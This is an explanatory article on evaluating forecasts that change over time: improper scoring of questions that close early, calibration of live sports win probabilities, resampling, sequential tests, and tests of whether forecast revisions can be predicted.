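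Good Judgment Inc told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It had raised the matter with IARPA during the tournament, but other participants voted against correcting it. The company also said that its in-house platform for superforecasters used a proper rule.

The flaw is therefore relevant to the tournament's results, including the value of extremizing. The Good Judgment Project pushed its combined forecasts away from 50%, for instance from 70% to 85%, and found that this improved them. Sempere and Lawsen describe an event with a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question and no chance afterwards. Under the open-days average, a forecast of 75% in the first half has an expected score of 0.150, while the honest 60% has 0.168. Lower scores are better, so extremizing improves the score without adding accuracy.

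That example only covers forecasts above 50%. If the chance were 30%, the best forecast would be 46%, and extremizing to 15% would be a move in the wrong direction. The flaw rewards higher forecasts, not more extreme ones, so it could account for only part of the benefit of extremizing. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on the project's findings was small. They think an undeserved advantage of 10% or 20% would not have changed the winner, because by Good Judgment's own figures its superforecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team.

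Metaculus changed how it handled early resolutions well before this critique. Its *New scoring system* (2016) lists the fix as one benefit of that year's overhaul.

There is no clear sign that the other platforms that shared Good Judgment Open's software, made by the company Cultivate Labs, adopted an adjustment for questions that close early. One of them was Foretell, which was started by a research centre at Georgetown University and named in the 2021 critique. It became INFER at the University of Maryland and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by the research organisation RAND. The initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) describes the Brier score and the score relative to the crowd, and explains that staff can resolve a question when the event occurs, but mentions no adjustment for closing early. This is weak evidence, because it leaves the details of the calculation to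 separate articles. The programme has since ended, and its archive ranks forecasters by relative Brier score over 298 questions. The programme also sponsored a 2025 policy tournament that Metaculus (2025) ran on its own platform, where score truncation applies.

The strongest evidence about Good Judgment Open itself is still the formula from 2020 and the critique from 2021. Its older leaderboards, and the superforecasters chosen from them, reflect the uncorrected rule.

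### Weights that grow towards the close

Some scorers want later errors to count for more, as in the time-weighted Brier score. The score can still be proper if the scorer fixes each calendar day's weight when the question opens. In the two-day example, if day one always counts for one third and day two for two thirds, day one's share is the same whether or not the event happens, so the best first forecast is 40%.

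The distortion comes from dividing by the total weight of the days the question was open, as Schuler and colleagues do in their 2020 proposal, which weights each day by the square root of its number. Weights that grow over time make the distortion worse, because an early close removes the heaviest days from the total and so raises the first day's share by more than it would with equal weights. In the two-day example, an early close raises that share from one third to one with linear weights. The first-day forecast with the best expected score is 50% with equal weights, 53% with square-root weights, 57% with linear weights and 61% if the weights grow by a factor of 2.7 a day.

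Giving the final forecast extra weight can also distort forecasts. Metaculus once gave a 50% bonus for the final forecast, but only if the question reached its closing date before it resolved. It dropped the bonus for questions closing after April 2022. Such a bonus favours low forecasts near the closing date, because it is more likely to apply when the event has not happened. In the two-day example, counting the second day double whenever the event never happened would lower the best forecast for that day from 25% to 14%.

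A forecast can matter more in some outcomes than in others. For example, an early warning matters most if the disaster comes early. Philosophers have argued about whether a proper score can reflect this. Janda (2023), in *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance*, responds to Levinstein's claim that no strictly proper rule in a broad class can let the importance of an error depend on the outcome. For a tournament, it is safer to give extra weight to the early days of every question, whatever happens on those days.

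### Why honest forecasts drift down

Even under a proper rule, forecasts on deadline questions tend to fall while nothing happens. Let p be the present forecast, h the chance that the event happens before the next one, and p′ the next forecast if it does not happen and the forecaster learns nothing else. The present forecast has to equal the average of the two possibilities:

p = h × 1 + (1 − h) × p′

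so

p′ = (p − h) / (1 − h).

This is lower than p whenever h is above zero and p is below 100%. In the two-day example, the forecast falls from 40% to 25%.

The martingale property concerns the average over all possible paths, including those on which the event happens. From 40%, the forecast has a 20% chance of jumping to 100% and an 80% chance of falling to 25%, so its expected value is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 25% = 40%. Someone who looks only at questions that are still open sees the falls but not the jumps.

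The same mistake is easy to make with stored data. If a platform records each forecast but does not add the outcome as the last entry, the record has no upward jump when the event happens. Every recorded revision in the two-day example would then be a fall, although the forecaster was right throughout. Even a complete record can mislead when events are rare, because a set of 50 questions about 1% events will usually contain no jump.

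How fast a forecast should fall depends on when the event can happen. Alex's forecast drops from 24% to 5% after the review and then stays level for the rest of the year, because all the remaining risk is at the end. If the risk is spread evenly, the forecast should fall gradually. Sempere and Lawsen use an event with a 25% chance of happening at noon on each of four days, if it has not already happened. The table compares the honest forecasts with those with the best expected score when the scorer averages over open days.

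| Morning of | Honest forecast | Best forecast under the open-days average |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 68% | 84% |
| Day 2 | 58% | 68% |
| Day 3 | 44% | 48% |
| Day 4 | 25% | 25% |

The flawed rule gives the exaggerated path an expected score of 0.178 and the honest path 0.193. When the weights are fixed in advance and days after resolution are scored as zero, the exaggerated path scores 0.163 and the honest path 0.154. Both paths fall every day, so a downward drift does not reveal a forecaster who is gaming the rule, but the exaggerated path starts too high and falls too fast.

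Sempere and Lawsen think this pattern appears in a Good Judgment Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. They think the crowd's forecast started far too high, and they compare it with two smooth paths. One starts at 66% and spreads the risk evenly over the question's 182 days, so it falls to about 42% at the halfway point. The other uses Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of an event from how long it has gone without happening. Prayut had been in office for 2,346 days, so this path starts at about 7%.

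They do not believe that forecasters inflated their numbers on purpose. A scoring rule can inflate forecasts unintentionally, because people treat their scores as feedback and those who happen to start with high forecasts rise up the leaderboard. But reasons unrelated to scoring can also lead a crowd to overestimate the chance that a leader will lose power, and a single question is not enough to separate the two explanations.

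## Calibration while the event unfolds

To tell whether a crowd habitually starts too high, a scorer needs hundreds of questions that go through the same stages, not just one like the question about the Thai prime minister. The scorer can then compare all the forecasts made at a given stage with the outcomes. Live sports provide such questions. An NBA game lasts 48 minutes unless it goes to overtime, the league plays about 1,200 games a season, and ESPN updates its win probability several hundred times per game.

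### One plot for every play

A calibration plot groups forecasts by value and compares the forecasts in each group with how often the event happened. The obvious way to check a season of win probabilities is to put the forecasts from every play of every game into one plot.

A calibration plot that pools forecasts made at different times can look perfect even when the forecasts are wrong. Suppose a model gives the home team a 70% chance at half-time in 1,000 games, and a 70% chance with five minutes left in 1,000 other games. The home team wins 620 of the first set and 780 of the second. The pooled result is 1,400 wins in 2,000 games, exactly 70%, because the two errors cancel. Someone who bet on the home team at half-time, at odds matching the forecasts, would have lost money.

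Robberechts, Van Haaren and Davis (2019), in *Who Will Win It?*, drew pooled plots for four models of soccer matches, using 2,227 matches, each divided into 100 slices. One model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), did well overall, but its forecasts of a draw became unreliable late in the match. A pooled plot has no time axis, so they also plotted each model's scores by stage of the match.

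Late in a game, most forecasts are close to 0% or 100%, and a calibration plot with fixed groups misrepresents them. A common method is to group all forecasts between 0% and 10% and compare how often those teams win with the midpoint, 5%. If most of the forecasts are about 1% and the teams win 1% of the time, the plot shows a four-point error even though the forecasts are accurate.

The updates from one game also share one outcome. If a team's forecast stays between 90% and 95% for 100 updates and the team then loses, that one loss adds 100 failures to the plot. If 10,000 forecasts in that range came from 10,000 different games, the observed frequency would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.26 points. If they came from 100 games with 100 updates each, the standard error would be 2.6 points. Treating those updates as independent would therefore understate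 the standard error by a factor of ten.

### A calibration plot at each moment

In *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction*, Yeh, Rice and Dubin (2020) drew a separate plot for each moment of the game, so that every game counted once in each plot. They used ESPN's forecasts for the 2018–19 season, with 1,213 games left after removing those with errors or missing values. They measured time as the share of the game completed, left out overtime, and interpolated linearly between updates so that every game had a forecast at every moment.

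At half-time, for example, the method ranks the 1,213 forecasts and splits them into ten groups of about 121 games. Because the groups are based on rank, none is empty. For each group, the plot shows the median forecast against the share of games that the home team won, with a 95% interval around that share. Yeh and colleagues widen the intervals to allow for looking at ten groups at once, and they use the Wilson interval because the textbook formula fails near 0 and 1. If all 121 home teams in the lowest group lost, the textbook interval would have zero width, while the widened Wilson interval would run from 0% to about 6%.

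Forecasts above 99.5% or below 0.5% were set aside and checked separately, with each game counted once. ESPN's forecast for the home team rose above 99.5% at some point in 555 games, and the home team won 553 of them. It fell below 0.5% in 343 games, and the home team won one of them.

Doing this for every moment gives a stack of plots. Joining the upper ends of all the intervals forms one calibration surface, with time along one axis and the forecast along the other, and joining the lower ends forms a second. Under perfect calibration, the share of wins equals the forecast, which forms a tilted plane. If a forecaster is well calibrated, this plane should lie between the two surfaces throughout the game.

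Surfaces are hard to read, so Yeh and colleagues reduce them to two lines over time. The first line shows the upper end of the interval minus the forecast, taking the smallest value among the ten groups at each moment. If it drops below zero, at least one group of teams won less often than forecast by more than luck would explain. The second line does the same for groups that won more often than forecast.

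A model that always gives the home team a 59.3% chance of winning, the share of home wins over ten earlier seasons, passes this check even though it never distinguishes one game from another. A model that uses only the score difference, and so ignores home advantage, fails early in the game and improves later. A pooled plot could have hidden this pattern. ESPN's forecasts were generally well calibrated throughout.

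The check is not very sensitive. With 121 games in a group, the interval around a frequency of 95% extends five or six points each way, so a forecaster who said 97% when the true probability was 95% would usually pass. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner ran a similar check on far more games, 8,265 from the NBA and 1,848 from the National Football League (NFL), at 20 moments in each game. They found errors in ESPN's forecasts for both leagues, mostly late in games and when the forecast was near 0 or 1.

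### Comparing two forecasters across a game

One forecaster's scores at each stage are of little use on their own, because forecasting gets easier as a match goes on. In *Rethinking Evaluation Metric for Probability Estimation Models Using Esports Data*, Choi, Kim and Lee (2023) simulated a perfect model, whose forecasts always equal the true win probability. Its average Brier score was 0.1995 when the true probabilities clustered around 50%, as they do early in a match, and 0.1241 when most were near 0 or 1, as they are later.

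Yeh and colleagues therefore compare two forecasters at the same moment in the same games. If a and b are the two forecasts for a game and y is the outcome, the loss difference at that moment is the average over all games of

(a − y)² − (b − y)² = a² − b² − 2y(a − b).

A value below zero favours the forecaster who said a. The outcome appears only in the last term, so the expected value follows from replacing y with the true probability p, which gives

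(a − p)² − (b − p)².

Nobody knows p, but the difference between two Brier scores still estimates, without bias, how much closer one forecast was to it.

Lai and colleagues proved that over many games the average difference follows a bell curve around its true value. For one game its variance is 4(a − b)²p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is never above 0.25, the variance is at most (a − b)², which contains no unknowns. If m is the average squared gap between the two forecasts and N is the number of games, the 95% interval extends at most

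1.96 × √(m / N)

on either side of the observed difference. Plotting the difference and its interval at every moment shows when in the game one forecaster is better.

If one forecaster always gives the true probability and another is always five percentage points off, their expected Brier scores differ by 0.05², or 0.0025. With 1,213 games, the interval around that difference extends 0.0028 each way, so a whole season is often too short to tell the two forecasters apart at any single moment in a game.

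A small advantage that lasts all game may still be detectable, so Yeh and colleagues also test the whole curve at once. They square the loss difference at each moment, average the squares over the game and multiply by the number of games. To judge how large this total could be by luck, they must account for lucky stretches that last several minutes, since neighbouring moments in a game are almost identical. They measure how the gap between the two forecasts at each moment varies with the gap at every other moment, and use this to simulate totals for two equally good forecasters. The p-value is the share of simulated totals at least as large as the real one. Each game enters as one curve, so splitting it into more updates does not make the result look more certain.

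In simulated basketball games with known win probabilities, the test found a significant difference between two equally good models in fewer than 5% of runs at the 5% level. Its power to distinguish a correct model from one that ignored the strength of the teams was 38% with 100 games, 75% with 250 and 98% with 500. Because the test squares the differences, it can also detect a difference when one model is better early and worse late, so the reader needs the curve to see which model is better and when.

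ESPN's forecasts beat four simple models, which used only the teams' pre-game strength, only the score difference, only which team was leading, or both strength and the leader. They did not beat a logistic regression that used team strength and the score difference. The regression had slightly better Brier scores than ESPN for most of the game, except in the last moments, but the difference was not significant at any moment or over the whole game.

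Yeh and colleagues conclude that the other factors in ESPN's model bring no clear benefit before the final moments. The simple model used ESPN's pregame forecast as its measure of team strength, but they report that other measures gave much the same results. The comparison is therefore mainly about how well each model updates during play, and the simple model, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic, did as well as ESPN's proprietary one.

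### What a large set of plays is worth

The past games used to train win-probability models have the same weakness as a pooled calibration plot, because hundreds of plays share one result. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, measured the effect by inventing a game simple enough that they could calculate its true win probabilities.

In their "random walk football", the ball starts at midfield and moves one step left or right on each play with equal probability. Reaching either end scores a point for one of the teams and returns the ball to midfield. The game ends after 56 plays, and a coin flip settles a tie. The true win probability in any situation can be calculated by working backwards from the last play. They generated 4,101 games, to match a real NFL dataset, and trained a machine-learning model on all 229,656 plays. Then they trained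 the same model on sets in which every play came from a different game.

The 229,656 plays were equivalent to about 128,000 independent ones, or 56% as many. The figure fell to 31% with half as many games and rose to 84% with twice as many. Brill and colleagues expect the loss to be larger in real football, which has many more possible situations.

Analysts still benefit from using every play. A model trained on all 56 plays of each game was much more accurate than one trained on a single play per game, because the extra plays cover many more situations.

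They also tested how well one can estimate the uncertainty in a model's forecasts. The usual method, the bootstrap, refits the model on many new datasets, each drawn at random from the original with repeats. The spread of the resulting forecasts gives an interval. They aimed for intervals that would contain the true win probability 90% of the time.

| What the bootstrap draws | Intervals that contain the true probability | Average width |
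|---|---|---|
| Single plays | 60% | 2.7 points |
| Whole games | 71% | 3.6 points |
| Whole games, then plays within each game | 76% | 4.2 points |
| As above, but with only 35% as many games | 90% | 6.3 points |

Resampling single plays did worst. Resampling whole games helped but still gave intervals that were too narrow, because a bootstrap only reuses old games. Brill and colleagues could find the right setting, 35%, only because they knew the true probabilities, which nobody knows for real games. Even in this simplified version of football, with 16 seasons' worth of games, an interval of the right width around a forecast of 60% would run from about 57% to 63%. The data therefore usually can't settle whether a team's chance was really 60% or 62%.

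Someone who scores existing forecasts has an easier job because they don't have to refit a model. They should resample whole games, or whole questions in a forecasting tournament, and never single forecasts, so that each draw includes an entire probability path. Yeh and colleagues' evaluation season has 572,546 updates, around 470 per game. Resampling these one by one could make the intervals about 22 times too narrow, since the square root of 470 is about 22.

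Games can also be linked to one another. The same 30 teams play all season, so one badly rated team can affect dozens of games. To account for this, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner resample teams instead of games, drawing with replacement, and weight each game by the product of how many times each of its two teams was drawn. Similarly, if five tournament questions depend on the same election, the scorer should keep them together when resampling.

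### Checking results as they come in

Results arrive one game at a time, so anyone comparing two forecasters will be tempted to check before the season ends. Repeated checks with an ordinary significance test raise the rate of false alarms. If two forecasters are equally good and someone tests at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points, stopping at the first significant result, they will declare a winner about 19% of the time.

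Sequential tests avoid this by measuring evidence as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with $1 and, before each game, bets against the claim under test, for example that one forecaster is no better than another. The odds are set so that, if the claim is true, the gambler cannot expect to gain. In that case, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone checks. The mathematician Jean Ville proved this in 1939. The same reasoning applies to a team's chance of ever reaching 90%, because an average that does not rise limits how many of the values can be large.

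Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, use this idea to build a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after each game, that with 95% probability all contain the true average difference in score up to that point. The method requires no assumptions about how the outcomes arise, but the score must be bounded, so it works with the Brier score and needs changes for the log score. They applied it to forecasts of 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019 by the statistics site FiveThirtyEight and by Las Vegas bookmakers. The evidence favoured the bookmakers, but only from about the 10,000th game, roughly four seasons in.

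The meaning of such a result depends on the claim tested. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, test whether one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every occasion. Rejecting that claim shows only that the other forecaster was better at some point, which is unsurprising for two unrelated forecasters. Choe and Ramdas test whether one is at least as good on average, which is usually what people want to know. They accept that testing the stricter claim makes sense when one model is an improved version of the other.

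*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) presents calibration tests that remain valid no matter when someone stops collecting data, and applies them to weather forecasts.

These methods follow a series of events, and their basic versions require one score per event. To use them on probability paths, a scorer must first reduce each path to one number, such as the time-averaged score or the score at half-time. Treating each update as a new event would bring back the problem of shared outcomes.

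### How often the loser should have looked safe

All these checks use moments that the scorer chose in advance, but fans and journalists pick the loser's best moment after the game. Calibration also determines how high those peaks should be. The argument that gave the 11% figure for an even game shows this, and it works for any starting probability.

Suppose a team starts with probability s, its probability moves without jumps, and x is a level at or above the starting probability of both teams. The team reaches x in a share s/x of all games. It wins in a share s, and passes x every time it does. So it reaches x and then loses in a share

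s/x − s = s(1 − x)/x.

Its opponent starts at 1 − s and does the same in a share (1 − s)(1 − x)/x. Adding the two gives

(1 − x)/x,

and the starting probability has dropped out.

| Loser's win probability once reached | Share of games | Games in an NFL season of 256 | Games in an NBA season of 1,230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33% | 85 | 410 |
| 90% | 11% | 28 | 137 |
| 95% | 5.3% | 13 | 65 |
| 99% | 1.0% | 2.6 | 12 |
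| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The starting probability does affect which team collapses. Dividing the share of games in which a team collapses by its chance of losing, 1 − s, gives the frequency of collapses among its losses. A favourite that starts at 80% reaches 90% or higher in 44% of the games it loses, compared with less than 3% for an underdog that starts at 20%.

Forecasts that move in jumps produce fewer such peaks. Suppose a game stays at 50% until one decisive play moves it to 95% or 5%. The eventual loser reached 90% or higher only if the team at 95% lost, which happens in 5% of games instead of 11%. Because jumps lower the rate, a league with more of these peaks than the formula gives has a badly calibrated feed.

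Pipping-Gamón and Wyner used this to test ESPN's forecasts for the 2018 to 2024 seasons. For each game, they compared the loser's peak with the peaks that calibrated forecasts would produce from the same starting probability. If ESPN's forecasts were calibrated, at most 5% of games should fall in the most extreme 5%. The actual share was 4.5% in the NFL and 6.3% in the NBA, which amounts to about 100 collapses too many in 8,276 NBA games. The 95% interval for the NBA excess is 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. Ignoring the jumps cannot explain this excess, because jumps only make collapses rarer.

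Nobody could have chosen to bet at the loser's peak, because it can be identified only afterwards. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner also looked at the first time a team reaches a 95% chance of winning, which people can recognise as it happens. In the NBA, ESPN's forecasts at those moments implied that 4.2% of the teams would lose, but 6.5% did. In the NFL, the gap was 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance.

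This is consistent with Yeh and colleagues' finding that ESPN's basketball forecasts were well calibrated. Each group in their plots contains about 121 games at one moment, too few to reveal a gap of two percentage points. The later test uses nearly seven times as many games and focuses on the range where the errors are.

The peak test also misses some bad forecasts, because it detects only those that go too high too often. A feed that stayed near 50% until the final whistle would pass because it would produce no collapses.

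In contests with more than two entrants, the same formula gives an expected number of losers. According to *Fluctuations of Martingales and Winning Probabilities of Game Contestants* (2012), if all contestants start below a win probability of b and their probabilities move smoothly, the expected number who ever reach b is 1/b. Exactly one contestant wins, so the expected number of losers who reach b is 1/b − 1, or (1 − b)/b. In a party leadership race with ten candidates who all start below 20%, an average of four eventual losers should reach 20% at some point.

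### Judging a famous collapse

On 5 February 2017, the Atlanta Falcons led the New England Patriots 28–3 in the third quarter of the Super Bowl, and live models put Atlanta's chance of winning above 99%. The Patriots won 34–28 in overtime, and the game became a standard example of a failed forecast.

Under the formula, the loser should reach a 99% win probability in about one game in 99, or two or three times in a regular season. This game attracted more attention because it was the Super Bowl. If a calibrated model had covered all 51 Super Bowls up to then, the chance that at least one loser would have reached 99% was up to 40%. The game is therefore weak evidence that the models were wrong. ESPN's NFL forecasts over the following seasons also did not show more collapses than expected from calibrated forecasts.

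The higher the losing team's peak probability, the stronger the evidence against the forecast. Under the formula, a losing team should reach 99.9% in at most one game in 999, or about one every four NFL regular seasons. A forecast of 100% for a team that then loses is wrong regardless of the other games. ESPN's NBA feed gave such forecasts in 16 games. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner treat these as feed errors, and removing them hardly changed their result.

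A better response to a suspicious forecast is to check how often similar forecasts came true. The blog post *Exploring the Tail Behavior of ESPN's Win Probability Model* does this for college football. Its writer had complained for years that ESPN went above 99% too readily. The post examines cases in which ESPN gave a team trailing by 24 points or less under a 2% chance of winning, with more than about five minutes left. The trailing team won 1.02% of these 3,613 cases, with an interval from 0.72% to 1.36%.

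As a group, these teams won no more often than the 2% ceiling. This left the writer less worried but still somewhat suspicious. The count cannot show whether the forecasts were well calibrated, because it pools every forecast from 0% to 2%. If the average forecast in the group was 0.5%, comebacks happened about twice as often as ESPN predicted. A full check would compare the 1.02% win rate with the average forecast and count each game only once.

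## Whether the next revision can be predicted

If a forecaster uses all the available information, the next revision should average zero whatever has happened so far. A tester can check this from the forecasts alone, whether they come from a bank, a crowd or a language model. A calibration check has to wait for the outcome, and each question has only one, while a path of 30 daily forecasts contains 29 revisions.

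### Nordhaus's regression

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available at the time. Weak efficiency, which is easier to test, requires only that the forecast contain the information in the forecaster's own past forecasts.

Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, show why this makes revisions unpredictable. Let qₜ be the forecast on day t, rₜ the revision made that day and y the outcome. If the last revision, on day T, takes the forecast to the outcome, the error on any day is the sum of the revisions still to come:

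y − qₜ = rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + … + r_T

Whatever the revisions so far have been, an efficient forecaster's error averages zero both today and tomorrow. The two errors differ only by the next revision, rₜ₊₁, so that revision must also average zero, whether the last one was up or down. Each revision is therefore uncorrelated with earlier ones.

The test is a regression of each revision on the one before it:

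rₜ = α + β rₜ₋₁ + error

Under weak efficiency, α and β are both zero. A nonzero α means forecasts drift in one direction, and a nonzero β means the last revision helps predict the next. The tester can add older revisions to the right-hand side but doesn't have to include everything else the forecaster knew, because leaving information out does not invalidate the test.

Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday, news on Tuesday justifies 70%, and nothing else happens that week.

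| Forecaster | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Underreacts | 50% | 60% | 65% | 67.5% |
| Overreacts | 50% | 80% | 70% | 70% |

The second forecaster closes half of the remaining gap each day, so each revision is half as large as the last and β is 0.5. A forecaster who closed 80% of the gap each day would have a β of 0.2. Bakhshi and colleagues describe the efficient path as "spiky" and the underreacting one as smooth. Anyone watching the smooth path on Tuesday could have predicted Wednesday's rise, even though a smooth path may look more careful.

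The third forecaster overshoots by half and then corrects. If similar news arrived every day, β would be −0.3. But β can also be negative without any news. Suppose a forecaster's real view stays at 70%, but small random errors make the stated numbers 72%, 67% and 71%. A high number then tends to be followed by a fall, and β is about −0.5.

A positive β can also arise when the forecast is an average over many people. If half of them read the news on Tuesday and the other half on Wednesday, the average moves from 50% to 60% and then to 70%, even though each person went straight from 50% to 70%.

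### The likely direction and the average

*Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) points out that a rational forecaster can often predict the direction of the next revision. Its example is the 2022 French presidential election. In January, the Metaculus crowd gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. Suppose the forecast on the eve of the vote will be either 90% or 10%. To average 60%, it must reach 90% with probability 62.5%. A rise is therefore more likely than a fall, but the rise would be 30 points and the fall 50, so the expected revision is zero.

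Any forecast above 50% will usually rise as the event gets closer, and any forecast below 50% will usually fall. The downward drift on deadline questions is a special case of this. A tester who counts rises and falls would find a pattern even in a perfect forecaster's revisions.

The regression avoids this mistake because it uses averages, but, as on deadline questions, the sample must include enough of the rare large moves.

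### What the regression finds

Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of his 51 tests showed a positive correlation between revisions. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) had earlier examined about 1,200 forecast adjustments from 1978 to 1982. It found that major forecasters absorbed news slowly and seemed averse to large, rapid changes. A forecaster who fears looking inconsistent has a reason to spread one large revision over several months.

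Fuhrer's *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence* also found significant underreaction in surveys of professional forecasters and households. He used individual responses, so differences in when people read the news cannot explain his result.

The evidence is weaker in Bakhshi and colleagues' data on British inflation. Each month, Merrill Lynch asked about 70 fund managers to forecast inflation on a fixed date, and the researchers used the average forecast for each of seven dates. It was persistently too high for six of the seven, but its revisions showed no clear inefficiency. With about 22 revisions per date, the standard error of β would be roughly 0.08 at best, so the test would usually miss a β of 0.1. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) recommends pooling several events to make the test more powerful when each has few forecasts. Pooling also guards against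 wrongly faulting forecasters when one late shock leaves every forecast for a single date too high.

Crowds and markets that forecast yes/no events often show the opposite pattern. *Is Metaculus slow to update* found that daily changes in the crowd's median forecast tended to reverse, based on about 1,000 questions. In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) found that daily price changes were weakly or negatively correlated in more than 2,500 political markets during the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. These reversals could mean that traders and forecasters overreacted, but a few small trades or casual forecasts that moved the number for a day would produce the same pattern.

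Separating these explanations requires an independent estimate of how much the news should have moved the forecast. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (Angelini and De Angelis, 2026) built one for 1,438 NBA games on Kalshi, an exchange where a contract pays a dollar if a given team wins, so its price works as a probability. Every minute, the model estimated each team's chance of winning from the pre-game price, the score and the time left. For each game, the researchers fitted the model only to other games. Its average Brier score was 0.164, the same as that of the live price.

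When the model's estimate rose by 10 points within a minute, the price rose by about 6.4 points in the same minute. A shortfall of 10 points predicted that the price would rise a further 2.0 points over the next five minutes. The margins of error are clustered by game.

Errors in the model could explain part of the shortfall, because a price should not follow a mistaken estimate. Angelini and De Angelis prefer a check that subtracts later changes in the model's estimate, which gives a catch-up of 4.6 points instead of 2.0. But if the estimate jumps by mistake and then falls back, that check counts the fall as the price catching up, even if the price never moved. The 2.0 figure is safer because it uses only later changes in the price.

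Traders could not easily have profited from the delay, because buying at the asking price and selling at the bid lost money on average. Angelini and De Angelis also found that the delay was longer in thinly traded markets, especially after lead changes and other conspicuous events. Predictable revisions can therefore persist in a market as long as exploiting them costs more than it earns.

### From one number to a whole distribution

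Many economic forecasts are a single number, such as 3% inflation, and Nordhaus's test uses revisions to that number. But a forecast can also give a probability to every possible value, and a single number leaves out much of that information. Suppose a forecaster says on Monday that Saturday's temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 30 degrees, and on Tuesday narrows the range to between 15 and 25. The central forecast stays at 20 degrees, so its revision is zero, even though the forecaster has ruled out half of the original range.

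Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, choose a threshold and follow the probability that the outcome will fall below it. A shop might forecast a 75% chance of selling fewer than 10,000 units of a toy over the holidays. Selling fewer than 10,000 is a yes/no event, so these probabilities form an ordinary probability path, which is a martingale if the forecasts are efficient. To pool its products, the shop can set each one's threshold so that the first forecast gives a 75% chance of selling fewer. A month later, the average probability should still be 75%.

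They also regress revisions on the earlier forecasts, as well as on earlier revisions. This catches an error that Nordhaus's regression misses. Suppose a forecaster opens at 90% for events whose true chance is 80%, and at 10% for events whose true chance is 20%. The corrections average zero and there are no earlier revisions to predict them from, but the opening forecast predicts them.

The regression can also find predictability that does not exist. Foster and Stine simulated 250 series with correct forecasts and, within each series, regressed each revision on the four before it. Ordinary regression gave false positives because most of the movement came near the end and a few large revisions dominated the fit. They then predicted each revision from a regression fitted only to earlier data. In more than 90% of the series, these predictions were worse than always predicting no change.

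Their real data are the scores of 4,622 NBA games, recorded every 15 seconds. The first of their two models uses only the score and which team is at home. At any point in the game, it gives a home team that leads by five points a 75% chance of winning. They estimate that the chance is only about 69% after six minutes. Forecasts of 75% at that stage will therefore fall by about six percentage points on average by the end of the game, which makes their revisions predictable. The second model gives the lead more weight as the game goes on, which corrects much but not all of this error.

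Foster and Stine then apply what they call a martingale filter. Suppose an early scoring run adds eight points to the forecast at the end of the first quarter, five at half-time and two after the third quarter. In a martingale, the run would add the same amount to every later forecast, and only later news would change the forecast. The filter therefore replaces all three amounts with their average, five points. Foster and Stine prove that this never increases the expected squared error summed over the whole path.

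In 1,161 games not used to fit the models, the filter lowered the second model's average Brier score from 0.1598 to 0.1589. The gain is tiny but more than five times its standard error. The filter also brought the sum of squared revisions close to the value expected of a martingale. However, it can produce forecasts slightly below 0% or above 100%. It also needs many comparable paths to estimate its weights, such as those from a league's past seasons, so it can't be fitted to a list of one-off political questions.

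### Testing the whole distribution

Because a forecast can be right at one threshold and wrong at others, Wilkinson and Ferro test the entire distribution at once. Their theorem linking calibration to martingales covers distributions as well as single probabilities. They use it to build a test that assumes nothing about the size or pattern of the revisions.

Statisticians commonly check forecasts of a quantity by finding where the outcome falls in the forecast distribution. If the forecast is uniform between 10 and 30 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 24, the outcome is 70% of the way up. Over many calibrated forecasts, these percentages spread evenly between 0 and 100. Wilkinson and Ferro apply the same check to two successive forecasts by finding where a random draw from the later forecast falls in the earlier one. They call the results synthetic values.

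Suppose Monday's forecast is again 10 to 30 degrees, and new measurements on Tuesday narrow it to either 10 to 20 or 20 to 30, with equal probability. If Tuesday's forecast is 20 to 30, the tester draws a random temperature from that range, say 26, which is 80% of the way up Monday's range. If Tuesday's forecast is 10 to 20, the draw lands in the lower half. Over many weeks these synthetic values spread evenly across Monday's range, as they should. But if Tuesday's forecast were always 15 to 25, every synthetic value would lie between 25% and 75% of the way up, and the forecaster would fail the test even though the central forecast stayed at 20 degrees.

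The last value in each sequence compares the last forecast with the outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, all the values are evenly spread and independent of one another, and any standard test of random numbers can check this.

For a yes/no event, replacing each forecast with a random yes or no discards information. Suppose forecasts that should stay at 50% on average rise to 60%, with half of them at 90% and half at 30%. A tester who examines the revisions directly needs about 35 paths for the 10-point drift to reach the usual threshold of significance, while one who uses random draws needs about 92. Wilkinson and Ferro say it may be possible to test the revisions without random draws, but leave this for future work. When the forecasts are probabilities, the gambler's method from sequential testing offers one way, because no revision can exceed 100 points. If the path is a martingale,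 someone who makes small bets on the direction of each revision cannot expect to gain.

Wilkinson and Ferro illustrate their method with three invented forecasters and no real data. The first moves only halfway from the previous forecast to the best one, like the underreacting forecaster in the table above. This forecaster's synthetic values tend to be high after good news and low after bad news, so the method detects the same fault that Nordhaus's regression does.

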